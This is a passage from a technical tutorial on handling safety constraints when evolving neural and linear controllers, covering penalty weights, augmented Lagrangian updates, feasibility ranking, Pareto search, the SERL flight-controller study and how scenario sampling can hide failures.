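| Quadratic | 100 | 10.1% | 0.507 |

The threshold of 0.24 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable tracking cost rises as the limit tightens. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a textbook chapter on constrained optimisation, gives the general result that a single linear weight applied to several constraints must exceed the largest multiplier. For a quadratic penalty, the remaining violation is roughly the multiplier divided by 2w, in the notation used here. This approximation predicts a violation of 1.2 percentage points at w = 10, where the exact figure is 1.0, and 0.12 points at w = 100, which is almost exact. At w = 1 the remaining violation is too large for the approximation to hold.

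The chapter also proves, for a single equality constraint, that a smooth penalty cannot be exact in general. A smooth penalty is flat where the violation reaches zero, so the constrained optimum could minimise the total only if the tracking cost were flat there too. Exactness requires a kink at the limit. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, traces the idea to papers by Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967. The kink in a linear penalty causes difficulty for methods that rely on derivatives, but an evolutionary search uses only fitness values, so it has less reason to avoid the linear form.

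The result holds only if the constraint responds to the parameters at the limit. In the example, the overshoot shrinks so gradually as z approaches 1 that no finite linear weight removes it completely, which is why the last row of the first table has no threshold. Exactness is also local, because the chapter's guarantee is only that the constrained optimum scores better than nearby points. A search can still settle elsewhere, even at a point that violates the constraint, if no small change of the parameters reduces the violation.

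Whether a linear weight is exact also depends on the safety score. The example penalizes the worst violation. If V is instead the violation summed over time, a smaller violation is also briefer, so the sum shrinks faster than the violation's height. The sum therefore has zero slope at the limit, and a linear weight on it is no longer exact. In the example, a weight of 1 on the time integral of the violation leaves an overshoot of about 10.3 percent. The excess over the limit falls as the inverse square of the weight, so a larger weight easily makes it negligible, but not exactly zero.

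### Finding a weight when the formula is unknown

For a neural controller in a simulator, nobody knows the multiplier in advance, but comparing two controllers gives a first guess. Suppose a search without a penalty has returned the best tracker, with J = 0.500 and a violation of 0.063, and an engineer also has a cautious controller with k₂ = 4, J = 0.625 and no violation. The cautious controller's J is 0.125 higher and its violation is 0.063 lower, so it ranks higher if w is above about 2. That value can be the middle of a sweep over, say, 0.02, 0.2, 2, 20 and 200.

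Each weight needs its own search. If a search takes 20,000 simulated runs, as in the earlier cart example, testing five weights takes 100,000. Working up from the lowest weight and starting each search from the best controller found in the previous one can reduce that number. The textbook chapter describes the same procedure for its penalty methods and suggests multiplying the weight by 5 or 10 each time the result still violates the constraint.

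Plotting the winners' violation against their tracking cost helps in choosing the weight. The cart's winners at weights of 0.02 and 0.2 lie outside the limit, and those from 2 upwards fall on a single point. A real search produces scatter, so each weight should have several runs with different random seeds. If violation drops steeply over a range of weights while tracking cost barely rises, the chosen weight should lie above that range.

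*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a written rule for choosing the weight. The researchers tested eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and compared the return, the total reward from the task, with the return at a weight of zero. Among the weights whose return was not clearly lower, judged by a band of two standard errors, they chose the one with the lowest violation rate. They also excluded all weights above the point where the return had fallen to 75 percent of the unpenalized value. In one task, CarGoal, no weight met the rule, so they used 0.3 because its return came closest. Fixing the rule beforehand prevents anyone from picking the most flattering result, but this rule puts task performance first. For a controller that must not leave its rail, safety should come first, so the choice should be limited to weights whose winning controllers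 show no violation, and the one that tracks best should be chosen from among them.

When the weight is too low, a small violation typically persists from one generation to the next while the tracking cost keeps improving. If raising the weight shrinks the violation, the weight was the cause. If even a hundredfold increase makes no difference, the search may be stuck, or the scenario may be one that no controller can pass, like the cart that starts too fast to stop in time.

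The violation can be large. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests an algorithm that adjusts its penalty weight during training, up to a cap. With the cap at 2, the average safety cost was more than 8 times the permitted level in one task and 13.32 times in another, DroneCircle. In DroneCircle, it fell to 0.23 times the permitted level with a cap of 5, and to zero with a cap of 10. In tasks where the safety cost was already low, a higher cap could reduce the reward. The experiments used gradient-based learning from recorded data, so the specific values do not carry over to an evolutionary search.

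A weight just above the threshold is also too low in practice. With w = 0.25, a cart that overshoots by 12 percent has a total cost just 0.001 higher than the best permitted controller, a difference that noise in the simulation can easily hide. With w = 1, the difference is 0.016. Since a linear penalty has the same optimum at both weights, the higher one is the better choice.

Averaging over scenarios weakens the penalty further. Suppose the cart makes the same step in ten scenarios, but the overshoot limit applies in only one. Harder braking worsens tracking in all ten and removes a violation in one, so the threshold rises from 0.24 to 2.4. A fixed weight is therefore most likely to leave rare violations in place. Penalizing the worst scenario's violation instead of the average brings the threshold back to 0.24.

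With an exact penalty, a weight that is far too high leaves the optimum where it is but can keep the search from reaching it. The cautious controller has k₂ = 4 and J = 0.625. A controller with k₂ = 2.32, very close to the best permitted gain of 2.36, has J = 0.506 and overshoots by 10.7 percent. With a linear weight of 1, the second controller's total cost is 0.512 and it ranks first. With a weight of 100, its total cost is 1.19 and the search discards it in favour of the cautious one. When there is only one gain to tune, the search can still approach the limit gradually from the permitted side. With thousands of network weights, the path to a better controller may pass through candidates that violate the limit slightly, and the search can then stay near the first feasible candidate it finds. Random disturbances add to the effect, because if an occasional gust pushes the cart over the limit,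 a very high weight favours controllers that stay far away from it. The symptoms are a violation of zero early in the search, a tracking cost that hardly improves afterwards, and slow responses.

Even the right weight leaves no margin, because the best controller under an exact penalty overshoots by exactly the amount allowed. If the cart carries a load that makes it 20 percent heavier, the controller tuned to 10 percent overshoots by 13.3 percent. Raising w does not help, because the violation in the simulated scenario is already zero. Tightening the limit in the fitness function does. With a limit of 6.9 percent for the normal cart, the heavier one overshoots by exactly 10 percent, and J for the normal cart rises from 0.507 to 0.517. A tighter limit also needs a larger weight. In the first table, w = 0.5 is exact for a limit of 10 percent but too low for one of 5 percent. Tightening the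 limit can also compensate for the violation that a quadratic penalty allows. With w = 10 and a limit of 8.8 percent in the fitness function, the best candidate overshoots by 10.0 percent.

Other methods adjust the weight during the search or rank candidates without using a weight. A fixed weight is still a sensible first attempt because its effect is easy to see on a plot.

### An evolved flight controller

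Gavra and van Kampen (2024), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, used a penalty of this kind to train flight controllers. Their method, safety-informed evolutionary reinforcement learning (SERL), evolves a population of neural controllers alongside one that learns by TD3, a gradient-based reinforcement learning algorithm. In every generation, a copy of the TD3 controller replaces the least fit member of the population. The controllers fly a simulated Cessna Citation II, using a model validated against flight data. Each controller sets the elevator, ailerons and rudder so that the aircraft follows commanded pitch and roll angles without slipping sideways.

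The fitness function adds up a tracking penalty of at most 1 per time step. If the aircraft crashes, the function also adds 20 for every step left in the run. Like the penalty of Sazonov and colleagues, this removes any advantage of ending a run early. In a 20-second training run, a controller that crashes before the last second ranks below every controller that survives. Gavra and van Kampen found the factor of 20 by trial.

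SERL handles two further safety limits through mutation rather than the fitness function. The first is an angle of attack of 11 degrees, at or above which the wing is close to a stall. The second is a roll angle of 60 degrees, beyond which the simulated aircraft tended to enter an unstable spiral. SERL records when a controller crossed either limit, measures how strongly each network weight influences the commands at those moments, and then mutates the most influential weights least. The researchers point out that this discourages unsafe behaviour but does not guarantee that the resulting controllers are safe.

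They tested the controllers in ten cases, on longer runs of 80 seconds. The tracking error below is the average over pitch, roll and sideslip, each scaled by its expected range. SERL(50) has a population of 50. The baseline is a separately trained TD3 controller.

| Test case | Change from training | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | none (2,000 m, 90 m/s) | SERL(50) lower |
| Iced wings | maximum angle of attack down 30%, more drag | SERL(50) lower |
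| Shifted centre of gravity | 0.25 m towards the tail | SERL(50) lower |
| Limited aileron | ±1° instead of ±10° | SERL(50) 45% lower |
| Limited elevator | ±2.5° instead of ±10° | SERL(50) lower |
| Weakened elevator | 30% of normal effect | SERL(50) 6.4% lower, not significant |
| Jammed rudder | stuck at 15° | TD3 better by 6.1% |
| Faster flight | 150 m/s | TD3's error up 35.4% on its nominal value |
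| Higher flight | 10,000 m | SERL(50) up 60.1%, TD3 up 31.4% |
| Gust and sensor noise | 15 ft/s vertical gust for 3 seconds | little change |

By the paper's count, SERL wins nine of the ten cases. This comparison favours SERL because it uses the best member of the population for each case, and the best member could change under faults. A pilot whose aileron has just failed would not know which of the fifty controllers suits that fault. Gavra and van Kampen recommend developing a way to select the controller in flight.

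Safety and tracking did not visibly conflict in these experiments, but the design made a conflict unlikely. A crash also ruins tracking, and no trained controller ended a run early, so the crash penalty was zero for all of them. The commanded roll angles stayed within 45 degrees, 15 degrees below the limit, whereas in the cart example the best tracker had to break the limit. In populations of 10, the safety-informed mutation reached a significantly higher reward than two mutations that ignored the safety limits. These results don't show how much a penalty on the 60-degree limit would worsen tracking if the aircraft had to fly closer to it.

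Return did conflict with smoothness. Rapidly oscillating commands can score well in a simulator that damps them out, but they make a controller harder to use on real hardware. The researchers measured smoothness by the strength of the oscillations in the commands, weighting fast ones more heavily, and gave it a negative sign, so values near zero are smooth. TD3 without smoothing had the highest return in this comparison but a smoothness of −1,500. SERL(50) had a smoothness of −5 and a return similar to that of a version of TD3 whose training objective favoured smooth commands.

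The main experiments did not reward smoothness. In a separate test, Gavra and van Kampen added the smoothness score to the fitness, scaled to a size comparable with the tracking term. With a population of 10, the commands became smoother but tracking got worse. In the conference version of the paper, they explain that selection for smoothness removed the copies of the TD3 controller, which were supposed to drive the search. An added term can therefore worsen tracking more than the trade-off between the two goals requires, because it also changes which candidates survive to produce the next generation. Smoothing the TD3 controller itself recovered only part of the lost tracking performance.

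With a population of 50, neither measure improved smoothness, because the evolved controllers were already smooth. In the test with the limited aileron, the SERL(50) controller used less aileron than the TD3 controller and also tracked better. When the commanded roll angle changed from 3 to −3 degrees, the TD3 controller called for nearly 10 degrees of aileron when only one was available, while the SERL(50) controller stayed within the reduced range. The larger population needed 5 million training steps instead of 1 million, or roughly 17 hours instead of 200 minutes on the same computer.

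## Handling the constraint without a fixed weight

Finding a good penalty weight usually takes several searches. Rejection, feasibility-first comparison, stochastic ranking and Pareto search need no weight because they never add constraint violation to tracking cost. With adaptive Lagrange multipliers, there is still a penalty, but the program adjusts its weight during the search.

Four invented candidates show how the rankings differ. J is the tracking cost and V is the violation, both measured on the search's own test scenarios. Lower is better for both.

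| Candidate | J | V |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Q | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| R | 0.62 | 0 |
| S | 0.70 | 0.03 |

Only R is feasible on these scenarios. Under a fixed linear penalty, R ranks above P if the weight exceeds 2, but it ranks above Q only if the weight exceeds 11.

### Rejecting every infeasible candidate

The program simulates each candidate, discards any that violates a constraint, and ranks the rest by tracking cost. Of the four, only R survives.

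Rejecting infeasible candidates works if feasible ones are common. If one random controller in a hundred is feasible, a generation of twenty has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one, and a generation without any provides no basis for selecting among its candidates. Rejection also treats Q and P alike, although Q is much closer to the limit.

Rejecting candidates that violate the constraint also works badly with evolution strategies that compare pairs of candidates, θ + ηζ and θ − ηζ. The best controller often lies exactly on the limit. If θ is there and the limit is locally straight, one member of almost every pair violates it, so rejection leaves almost no complete pairs to compare.

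A related but gentler method adds the logarithm of the margin to the fitness, so the fitness falls without bound as a candidate approaches the limit. Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023) note in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* that this method, too, assumes a feasible controller at the start.

### Feasibility-first comparison

Deb's rules, named after the engineer Kalyanmoy Deb, compare two candidates at a time:

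1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
2. Of two feasible candidates, the one with the lower tracking cost wins.
3. Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the lower violation wins.

The order is R, Q, S, P. The rules need no weight and no feasible starting point, because the third rule moves the search towards the limit even when every candidate breaks it. With several constraints, the rules need a total violation, so the constraints have to be scaled before their violations are added.

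Their weakness is that tracking has no effect on a candidate's rank until the candidate is feasible. S ranks above P although it tracks far worse, and a controller that never moves the cart would rank above Q. The search can therefore get stuck near the first feasible controllers it finds, as it can with a very high penalty weight.

Random scenario sampling makes this worse. A controller that violates the constraint in 5 percent of scenarios still passes ten random ones about 60 percent of the time, and then ranks above every controller with an observed violation. Testing all controllers in a generation on the same scenarios at least prevents one from winning because it drew easier scenarios.

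### Stochastic ranking

Stochastic ranking, which Runarsson and Yao introduced in 2000, sometimes ignores constraint violations when comparing candidates. In Hu and colleagues' version, the program goes through a list of candidates from top to bottom, comparing each one with the next. For each comparison, it draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below a chosen tolerance, or if both candidates are feasible, the program places the better tracker first. Otherwise, it places the candidate with the lower violation first. The program makes as many passes through the list as there are candidates.

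A tolerance of 0 gives the feasibility-first order, and a tolerance of 1 ranks by tracking alone. With a tolerance of 0.45 and the starting order P, Q, R, S, R has a 43 percent chance of ranking first after four passes, Q has a 36 percent chance and P has a 21 percent chance. S never ranks first, because it is worse than Q and R on both criteria.

Because Q often wins, the search can explore just outside the limit, where small changes may lead to a feasible controller that tracks better than R. The method needs a population large enough for the chance results to even out, and it adds the tolerance as another setting to choose. Since P comes first about one time in five, the program should keep a record of the best feasible candidate and return that at the end.

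### Pareto search

One candidate dominates another if it is no worse on any score and better on at least one. Q and R both dominate S. None of P, Q and R dominates another, so all three belong to the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. The search keeps the front and breeds new candidates from it, and an engineer makes the final choice.

| Candidate | Feasibility-first | Stochastic ranking: chance of first place | Pareto search |
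|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4th | 21% | on the front |
| Q | 2nd | 36% | on the front |
| R | 1st | 43% | on the front |
| S | 3rd | 0% | dominated |

A single Pareto search shows the trade-off that would otherwise require separate runs with several weights. This is useful if the limit is negotiable. If the cart must never pass 0.35 m, simulating variants of P is mostly wasted effort.

The method also becomes less useful as constraints are added. If the scores were independent, then with tracking and one constraint, one candidate would dominate the other in half of all pairs. With four constraints, that would fall to one pair in sixteen, so nearly every candidate would be on the front and the ranking would barely distinguish between them. Belzner and Wirsing (2021) point out in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* that maintaining a Pareto front is much more complex than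 pursuing one goal, which is why many methods combine the goals into a single number.

### Adaptive Lagrange multipliers

The augmented Lagrangian is a penalty with two parts, and the program adjusts both during the search. With J as the tracking cost, the fitness is

h = −J − Σᵢ (λᵢc̃ᵢ + (μᵢ/2)c̃ᵢ²), with c̃ᵢ = max(cᵢ, −λᵢ/μᵢ)

Papers on evolution strategies usually write h = J − Σ(…), because their J is a reward to maximize. The other symbols are:

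- cᵢ is the score for constraint i, positive outside the limit and negative inside it.
- λᵢ is the current estimate of the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which tracking cost rises as the limit tightens.
- μᵢ is the penalty coefficient, which sets the strength of the squared term.
- c̃ᵢ is cᵢ with a floor. Without the floor, the squared term would start to penalize candidates for staying far inside the limit.

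After each search, or after each generation, the program updates the multiplier:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + μᵢcᵢ)

A violation raises λ, and a margin lowers it.

The cart with a 10 percent overshoot limit is an example of this effect. Here c is the overshoot minus 0.10, and the true multiplier is 0.24. In this example, λ starts at 0 and μ stays at 20.

| Search | λ during the search | Overshoot of the best candidate | c | λ after the update |
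|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.97% | 0.0097 | 0 + 20 × 0.0097 = 0.194 |
| 2 | 0.194 | 10.18% | 0.0018 | 0.194 + 20 × 0.0018 = 0.230 |
| 3 | 0.230 | 10.03% | 0.0003 | 0.236 |

The first search is the same as one with a fixed quadratic penalty of weight 10, which would leave the overshoot at about 11 percent however long it ran. Two updates remove almost all of the remaining violation. A fixed quadratic penalty would need a weight of about 360 to do as well.

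A quadratic penalty has zero slope at the limit, so only an enormous weight can make the remaining violation tiny. The multiplier λ supplies the missing slope. As λ approaches 0.24, the squared term has to supply less of it, so the weight μ can stay moderate.

In *Augmented Lagrangian Constraint Handling for CMA-ES*, Atamna, Auger and Hansen (2016) update λ in every generation and also adjust μ. With ten parameters, their rule raises μ by 1.7 percent if the constraint score has changed by less than a fifth of its size, or if the penalty has too little influence on the fitness compared with the search's own progress. Otherwise it lowers μ by 6.7 percent. They tested the method on seven mathematical functions with ten parameters and one linear constraint. It converged to the constrained optimum on all seven, and μ settled at a steady value. The functions were noise-free and had a known answer,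 so the tests show that the updates work but not how well they would work with a simulated robot.

*Augmented Lagrangian, penalty techniques and surrogate modeling for constrained optimization with CMA-ES* extends the tests to problems with up to 28 constraints. It reports cases where the method fails and finds that approximate models of the constraints can overcome some of the difficulties.

If no controller can pass a scenario, λ keeps rising. For example, if the cart can't avoid going at least 0.022 m past the limit, each round at μ = 20 adds at least 0.44 to λ, until tracking hardly affects fitness. Noise in c also disturbs λ, because the update multiplies it by μ. A chance error of 0.01 in c moves λ by 0.2, which is nearly its entire correct value. Averaging c over the generation or taking smaller steps reduces these swings.

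Changing λ also changes the scale of the fitness. A program that carries old candidates into the next generation has to recompute their fitness from the stored J and c, or it will compare fitness values calculated with different λ.

*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* uses the summed violation as its safety score c, which is never negative, so under the update rule above λ could rise but never fall. The method would act like a linear penalty whose weight grows until the violations stop, and could make the search as overcautious as a fixed weight that is far too high. A signed score, such as the smallest margin with its sign reversed, lets λ fall again.

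### Three systems from 2021 to 2023

Researchers have combined these methods with reinforcement learning in several ways. The three systems below predate the current work with evolution strategies, but each reveals a problem that new designs still face.

Hu and colleagues started from a hybrid in which a population of neural controllers generates data for a soft actor-critic learner. Earlier versions applied the constraint only to the learner and evolved the population for reward alone. With large penalties on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, violations fell quickly at first and then rose again, because data from the population pushed the learner back toward violations.

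Evolutionary constrained reinforcement learning (ECRL) applies the constraint both when ranking the population and when training the learner. Stochastic ranking orders the population by return and by the squared excess over the limit. The learner's reward includes a penalty, and each controller has its own Lagrange multiplier. When a copy of the learner replaces the lowest-ranked controller, the program updates that copy's multiplier using stored recent constraint scores, which makes the update less erratic.

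The researchers tested ECRL on five simulated robots, whose average torque per motor had to stay at or below 0.4 on a scale where full torque is 1. In the Ant task, every method met the limit. In Hopper and Swimmer, only ECRL did. No method met it in HalfCheetah or Walker2d, though ECRL exceeded it by the least. Removing either the ranking or the store of constraint scores made the results worse in most tasks, which supports applying the constraint to both the population and the learner.

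The multiplier itself may have contributed little, because with the published settings the learner's own multiplier starts at 0.001 and can rise by at most 0.000006 per generation. The constraint also applied to an average over the whole run, so a controller could satisfy it while exceeding 0.4 at many moments, which makes it less strict than a position limit that must hold at every step.

*Safety-Informed Mutations for Evolutionary Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini and Amato, 2022) builds safety into the mutation step instead. The system trains a controller with PPO, a standard gradient-based algorithm, and occasionally creates mutated copies of it. As in Gavra and van Kampen's flight controllers, the network weights that most affect the commands in unsafe states change least. The program divides the random change to each weight by that weight's sensitivity, which is its measured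 influence on those commands. For example, a random change of 0.1 becomes 0.05 for a weight with sensitivity 2.

A mutated copy replaces the current controller only if its reward is at least as high and its safety cost is lower. If the current controller were P, this Pareto comparison would reject Q, even though Q removes five sixths of the violation and tracks only very slightly worse.

In a simulated task where a walking robot with 12 joints had to reach targets without hitting obstacles, the method earned about as much reward as two constrained learning algorithms, with a much lower safety cost. A third constrained algorithm stayed within its cost limit but never learned to walk. In a simulated navigation task with a wheeled robot, the mutations again improved the balance between reward and collisions, although plain PPO earned more reward with more collisions. The method lowers the safety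 cost without a set limit, so there is no reason to expect zero violations.

Belzner and Wirsing adjust the weight by how confident the program is that the constraint holds. Their algorithm, Safe Neural Evolutionary Strategies (SNES), counts the runs that satisfied the constraint and those that did not. From these counts it computes the probability that the true success rate is at least the required one. If this confidence is below the required level, the search only reduces violations. Above that level, the return gains weight:

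λ = max(0, confidence − required confidence) / (1 − required confidence)

Here λ is the weight on return and 1 − λ is the weight on violation, so λ is not a Lagrange multiplier in the earlier sense. Suppose the constraint must hold in 85 percent of runs, with 98 percent confidence. After 20 runs without a violation, the confidence is 96.7 percent and λ is 0. After 40 such runs, it is 99.9 percent and λ is about 0.94.

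In one experiment with these requirements, a simulated agent had to follow a randomly moving particle and could get too close only a limited number of times. The share of successful runs settled just above 85 percent. A simpler variant, which used the success rate of the latest generation and ignored confidence, was safer than required and earned less return. In the other experiment, an agent had to reach a target on a small grid without meeting a moving obstacle. It easily exceeded the required 90 percent, because the quickest route also left the least time for collisions.

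The particle experiment shows a drawback of stating safety as a probability. Runs that violated the constraint had higher returns, so maximizing return favored using all the failures the requirement allowed. A stricter requirement is possible but needs far more evidence. For a 99.9 percent success rate at the same confidence, λ would stay at 0 until about 3,900 runs had finished without a violation.

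The running counts also mix results from many controllers, since the parameters change every generation. In the grid task, early failures kept the confidence too low after the controller had improved. Belzner and Wirsing therefore verify fixed controllers separately, and in the particle task some later controllers failed that check.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the successor to ECRL, drops the gradient-based learner. It trains a controller that assigns transport tasks to vehicles on a factory floor. The controller should finish all tasks quickly while keeping the average delay below a limit, but both results are available only after the last task. This makes it hard to trace a delay to a particular assignment with ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas an evolution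 strategy needs only the final scores.

The system makes mutated copies of the controller, ranks them by a form of stochastic ranking, and uses the ranks as fitness values to estimate the search direction. Ranks have no units, so an unusually large delay cannot dominate the update. The system also selects which past work records to train on, because some improve the controller more than others. Hu and colleagues report that the system outperformed five other algorithms on eight training cases and eight new ones, and that its controllers fully satisfied the constraints. However, a late delivery is a milder failure than a crash, and the limit again applies to the average delay.

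Work on robots has moved towards the augmented Lagrangian. Curcio and colleagues use it in SMC-ES, which tests the finished controller statistically instead of using confidence to set the weight during the search. *Micro Neural Policies* applies the same fitness to a quadrotor with limits on all twelve state variables, including position, speed, tilt and rotation. Each limit has its own multiplier, so the penalty can increase for the limits that the controller keeps breaking. The networks had two hidden layers of only 2 to 32 neurons each, and the controllers also flew a real quadrotor without further training. The constrained reinforcement learning algorithms used for comparison generally failed to learn with networks this small. Training again included counterexamples, so the result does not show how much the multipliers contributed.

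### Choosing a method

None of these studies compares all five methods on the same controller, so a rule for choosing among them has to be based mainly on how the methods work. A first step that takes little computation is to simulate 200 random candidates on the planned scenarios and count the feasible ones.

If most candidates are feasible, rejecting the infeasible ones is good enough for a genetic algorithm. If few or none are, feasibility-first comparison is a better start because it can still rank candidates when all of them are infeasible. If the search finds feasible controllers but their tracking stops improving, stochastic ranking can let it pass through slightly infeasible ones. Lowering the tolerance for violations to zero in the last generations brings the search back within the limit.

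The augmented Lagrangian is the natural choice for a neural network trained with an evolution strategy. It gives the two members of a pair different fitness values even when both violate the constraint, and it needs no feasible starting point.

Rejection and feasibility-first comparison are less suitable when scores are noisy, because one unlucky gust can send a good controller to the bottom of the ranking. Repeating the runs helps, as does averaging the constraint score before each multiplier update. If the requirement is a probability, such as success in 85 percent of runs, the confidence rule from SNES applies directly.

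Any of the methods is practical with one or two constraints, and Pareto search is worth the extra computation if the engineer can still change the limit. Separate multipliers are usually better for five or more constraints, though the failures reported on problems with up to 28 constraints are a reason to watch for any multiplier that keeps rising.

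## Scoring on sampled states, and what a clean score leaves open

Every method of ranking candidates relies on the scenarios the search simulates. A candidate that breaks no constraint in ten scenarios counts as feasible, even if it would break one in an eleventh.

### Choosing the scenarios

The initial states should cover the positions and speeds the system will have in service, including states in which it is already moving. They should exclude states from which no controller can recover. For the bare cart moving outwards, these are the states where 0.35 − position − speed²/20 is negative.

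In SMC-ES, Curcio and colleagues draw many initial states at random and use K-medoids clustering to keep a set number of representative ones, chosen so that the other draws lie as close as possible to one of them. This avoids running near-duplicates, but the chosen states tend to sit in the middle of their clusters. If the draws are spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3 m, three representatives lie near −0.2, 0 and 0.2 m, and none lies at the ends, where the limit is closest. An engineer can add the extremes by hand. This is manageable for a cart-pole, whose four state variables give 16 combinations of highest and lowest values, but a quadrotor's twelve variables give 4,096. If nobody knows where failures are likely, *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading tests evenly over the whole range.

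References should include large and small steps, targets near the limit, reversals, and a new step that arrives before the system has finished responding to the last one. Every run needs a stored sequence of disturbance values so that the program can replay a failure exactly.

A run has to last long enough for problems to develop. With k₁ = 4 and k₂ = 2.36, the cart's swings around its target shrink to about 1 percent of their initial size in 3.9 seconds, so a ten-second run can include two reference steps. SMC-ES begins with short runs and lengthens them as the controllers improve. This saves computing time, but the controllers selected early have passed only short tests.

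### Fixed scenarios or new ones

If all candidates face the same scenarios in every generation, the test is fair and a parent's score can still be compared with its children's. But the search can overfit by finding parameters that suit those scenarios and few others.

New scenarios in each generation prevent this but add noise, which is worst if each candidate draws its own. Suppose twenty candidates each violate a constraint in a fifth of all scenarios. If each is tested on its own ten, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one will show no violations and be mistaken for an improvement. Testing the whole generation on the same ten removes that unfairness, although an easy set can still make every candidate look safer than it is.

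Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017), in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, compared fixed and changing scenarios for a cart that balances two poles on a sloping surface. The slope, friction and initial state varied from trial to trial. A candidate's fitness was the share of time steps it survived, averaged over its trials. Every search was limited to 50 million trials. They then tested the winners on 1,000 random trials, where a perfect score was 1,000.

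| Trials during the search | Best number of trials per candidate | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Same throughout | 200 | 658.7 |
| New every generation | 25 | 709.5 |
| New every 100 generations | 25 | 760.2 |

More fixed trials helped only up to a point. With 300, the score fell again, presumably because the budget then allowed fewer generations. Redrawing the trials every 10, 25, 50, 100 or 200 generations worked about equally well. Milano and colleagues suggest that useful changes need a stable period to spread, while later changes in the trials keep the search from stalling. *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* (2018) also found that redrawing every 20 or 50 generations worked better than redrawing every generation.

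A score of 760 out of 1,000 is far from safe, and the fitness function in these experiments had no separate safety term. The researchers chose the best settings by their scores on the same 1,000 test trials, which makes the three figures slightly optimistic.

A reasonable default is to score all candidates on the same set of scenarios, keep that set for a few dozen generations, and include a core of extreme scenarios that never changes. When the set changes, the program has to score the surviving parents again, as Milano and colleagues did. Otherwise, a parent that scored high on an easy set can keep out better children. To check for luck, *Learning and evolution* (2023) evolves controllers on random initial states and then compares them on a fixed list.

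### A start that the search never tried

The earlier cart with k₁ = 4 and k₂ = 2.36 overshoots a 1 m step by exactly 10 percent when it starts from rest. If the search tests only that starting state, the controller violates no constraint and has the lowest tracking cost of any permitted gains.

Now let the cart start at the same place but already moving towards the target at 1 m/s. The gap e begins at 1 and shrinks at a rate of 1, and the solution of the equation of motion is

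e(t) = exp(−1.18t) · (cos 1.61t + 0.11 sin 1.61t)

Its lowest value is −0.119, after 1.63 seconds. The cart therefore peaks at about 1.12 m and breaks the 1.10 m limit.

| Starting speed | Peak with k₂ = 2.36 | Peak with k₂ = 2.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s away from the target | 1.109 m | 1.091 m |
| at rest | 1.100 m | 1.084 m |
| 0.5 m/s towards the target | 1.104 m | 1.087 m |
| 1 m/s towards the target | 1.119 m | 1.100 m |
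| 2 m/s towards the target | 1.203 m | 1.176 m |

Starting from rest is the mildest case, and any other starting speed makes the cart break the limit. A cart that starts 1 m short of the target and moving towards it at 1 m/s behaves exactly like one released from rest 1.19 m short, so it overshoots by 10 percent of 1.19 m. A cart that starts by moving away from the target gets 1.09 m from it before turning round.

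Such starts occur in ordinary use. During a 1 m step from rest, this cart reaches a top speed of 1 m/s after 0.58 seconds, having covered 0.41 m. If the reference then moves to 1.41 m, the cart is again 1 m short of its target, but it is now moving at 1 m/s.

Adding the 1 m/s start to the search would have worsened tracking only slightly. A braking gain of 2.48 keeps the peak just within the limit and raises the tracking cost for the start from rest from 0.507 to 0.512. The search did not select this gain because none of its scenarios penalized the lower one.

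### Other failures behind a clean score

Some failures occur inside the tested range but too rarely to show up. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid that, after 300,000 training runs, fell about once in 110,000 runs. A thousand random tests would have only a 0.9 percent chance of revealing such a fault. They trained a network to predict failures from the initial state, using data from earlier, weaker versions of the same controller. When this network chose the initial states, it took a median of 33 runs to find a failure. The method works only if the weaker versions fail in related ways. An evolutionary search produces many weak candidates, so it makes sense to store the scenarios in which they fail.

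Newer systems show the same problem. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck system. Random testing found no failures, but two methods that steered tests towards likely failures did.

A digital controller holds its command constant until the next measurement, and the system can leave the safe set before then. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) relates the size of the breach to the time step, how fast the system can change and how steeply the barrier function falls. To compensate, the paper tightens the barrier condition by an amount that grows with the time step.

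If the cart's acceleration never exceeds a, its position between two neighbouring checks can exceed the larger of the two checked positions by at most aΔt²/8, where Δt is the time between checks. This gives the earlier figures of half a millimetre for checks 0.02 seconds apart and 5 cm for checks 0.2 seconds apart. Requiring a margin of that size from the position limit at every check keeps the cart within the limit between checks too. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) points out that breaches between checks can be inconsequential at high sampling rates, which is plausible for half a millimetre on a 0.35 m rail but not for 5 cm.

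A controller can complete a clean run and still break a limit later. Suppose it balances the pole perfectly but lets the cart drift outwards at 1 cm per second. When the run ends after 20 seconds, the cart is at 0.20 m and the run is clean, but 15 seconds later the cart passes the limit. One much longer run per candidate would expose a steady drift. The program can also check where each run ends. If every run from a set of states stays safe and ends inside that set, the next run can start where the last one ended, so the system stays safe indefinitely under the same kinds of reference and disturbance. Testing only a sample of the states makes this conclusion plausible but doesn't prove it, because the argument needs every state in the set to pass.

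Averaging the margin across runs can hide a violation. If nine runs have a margin of 5 cm and one goes 5 cm past the limit, the average margin is 4 cm. Averaging only the violations, with safe runs counted as zero, gives 0.5 cm, and taking the worst run gives the full 5 cm. Curcio and colleagues use averages in the first search of SMC-ES because they speed up convergence, then switch to the worst case when they refine the controller. To save time, each step of the search uses only the scenarios with the worst combinations of reward and violation for the current controller.

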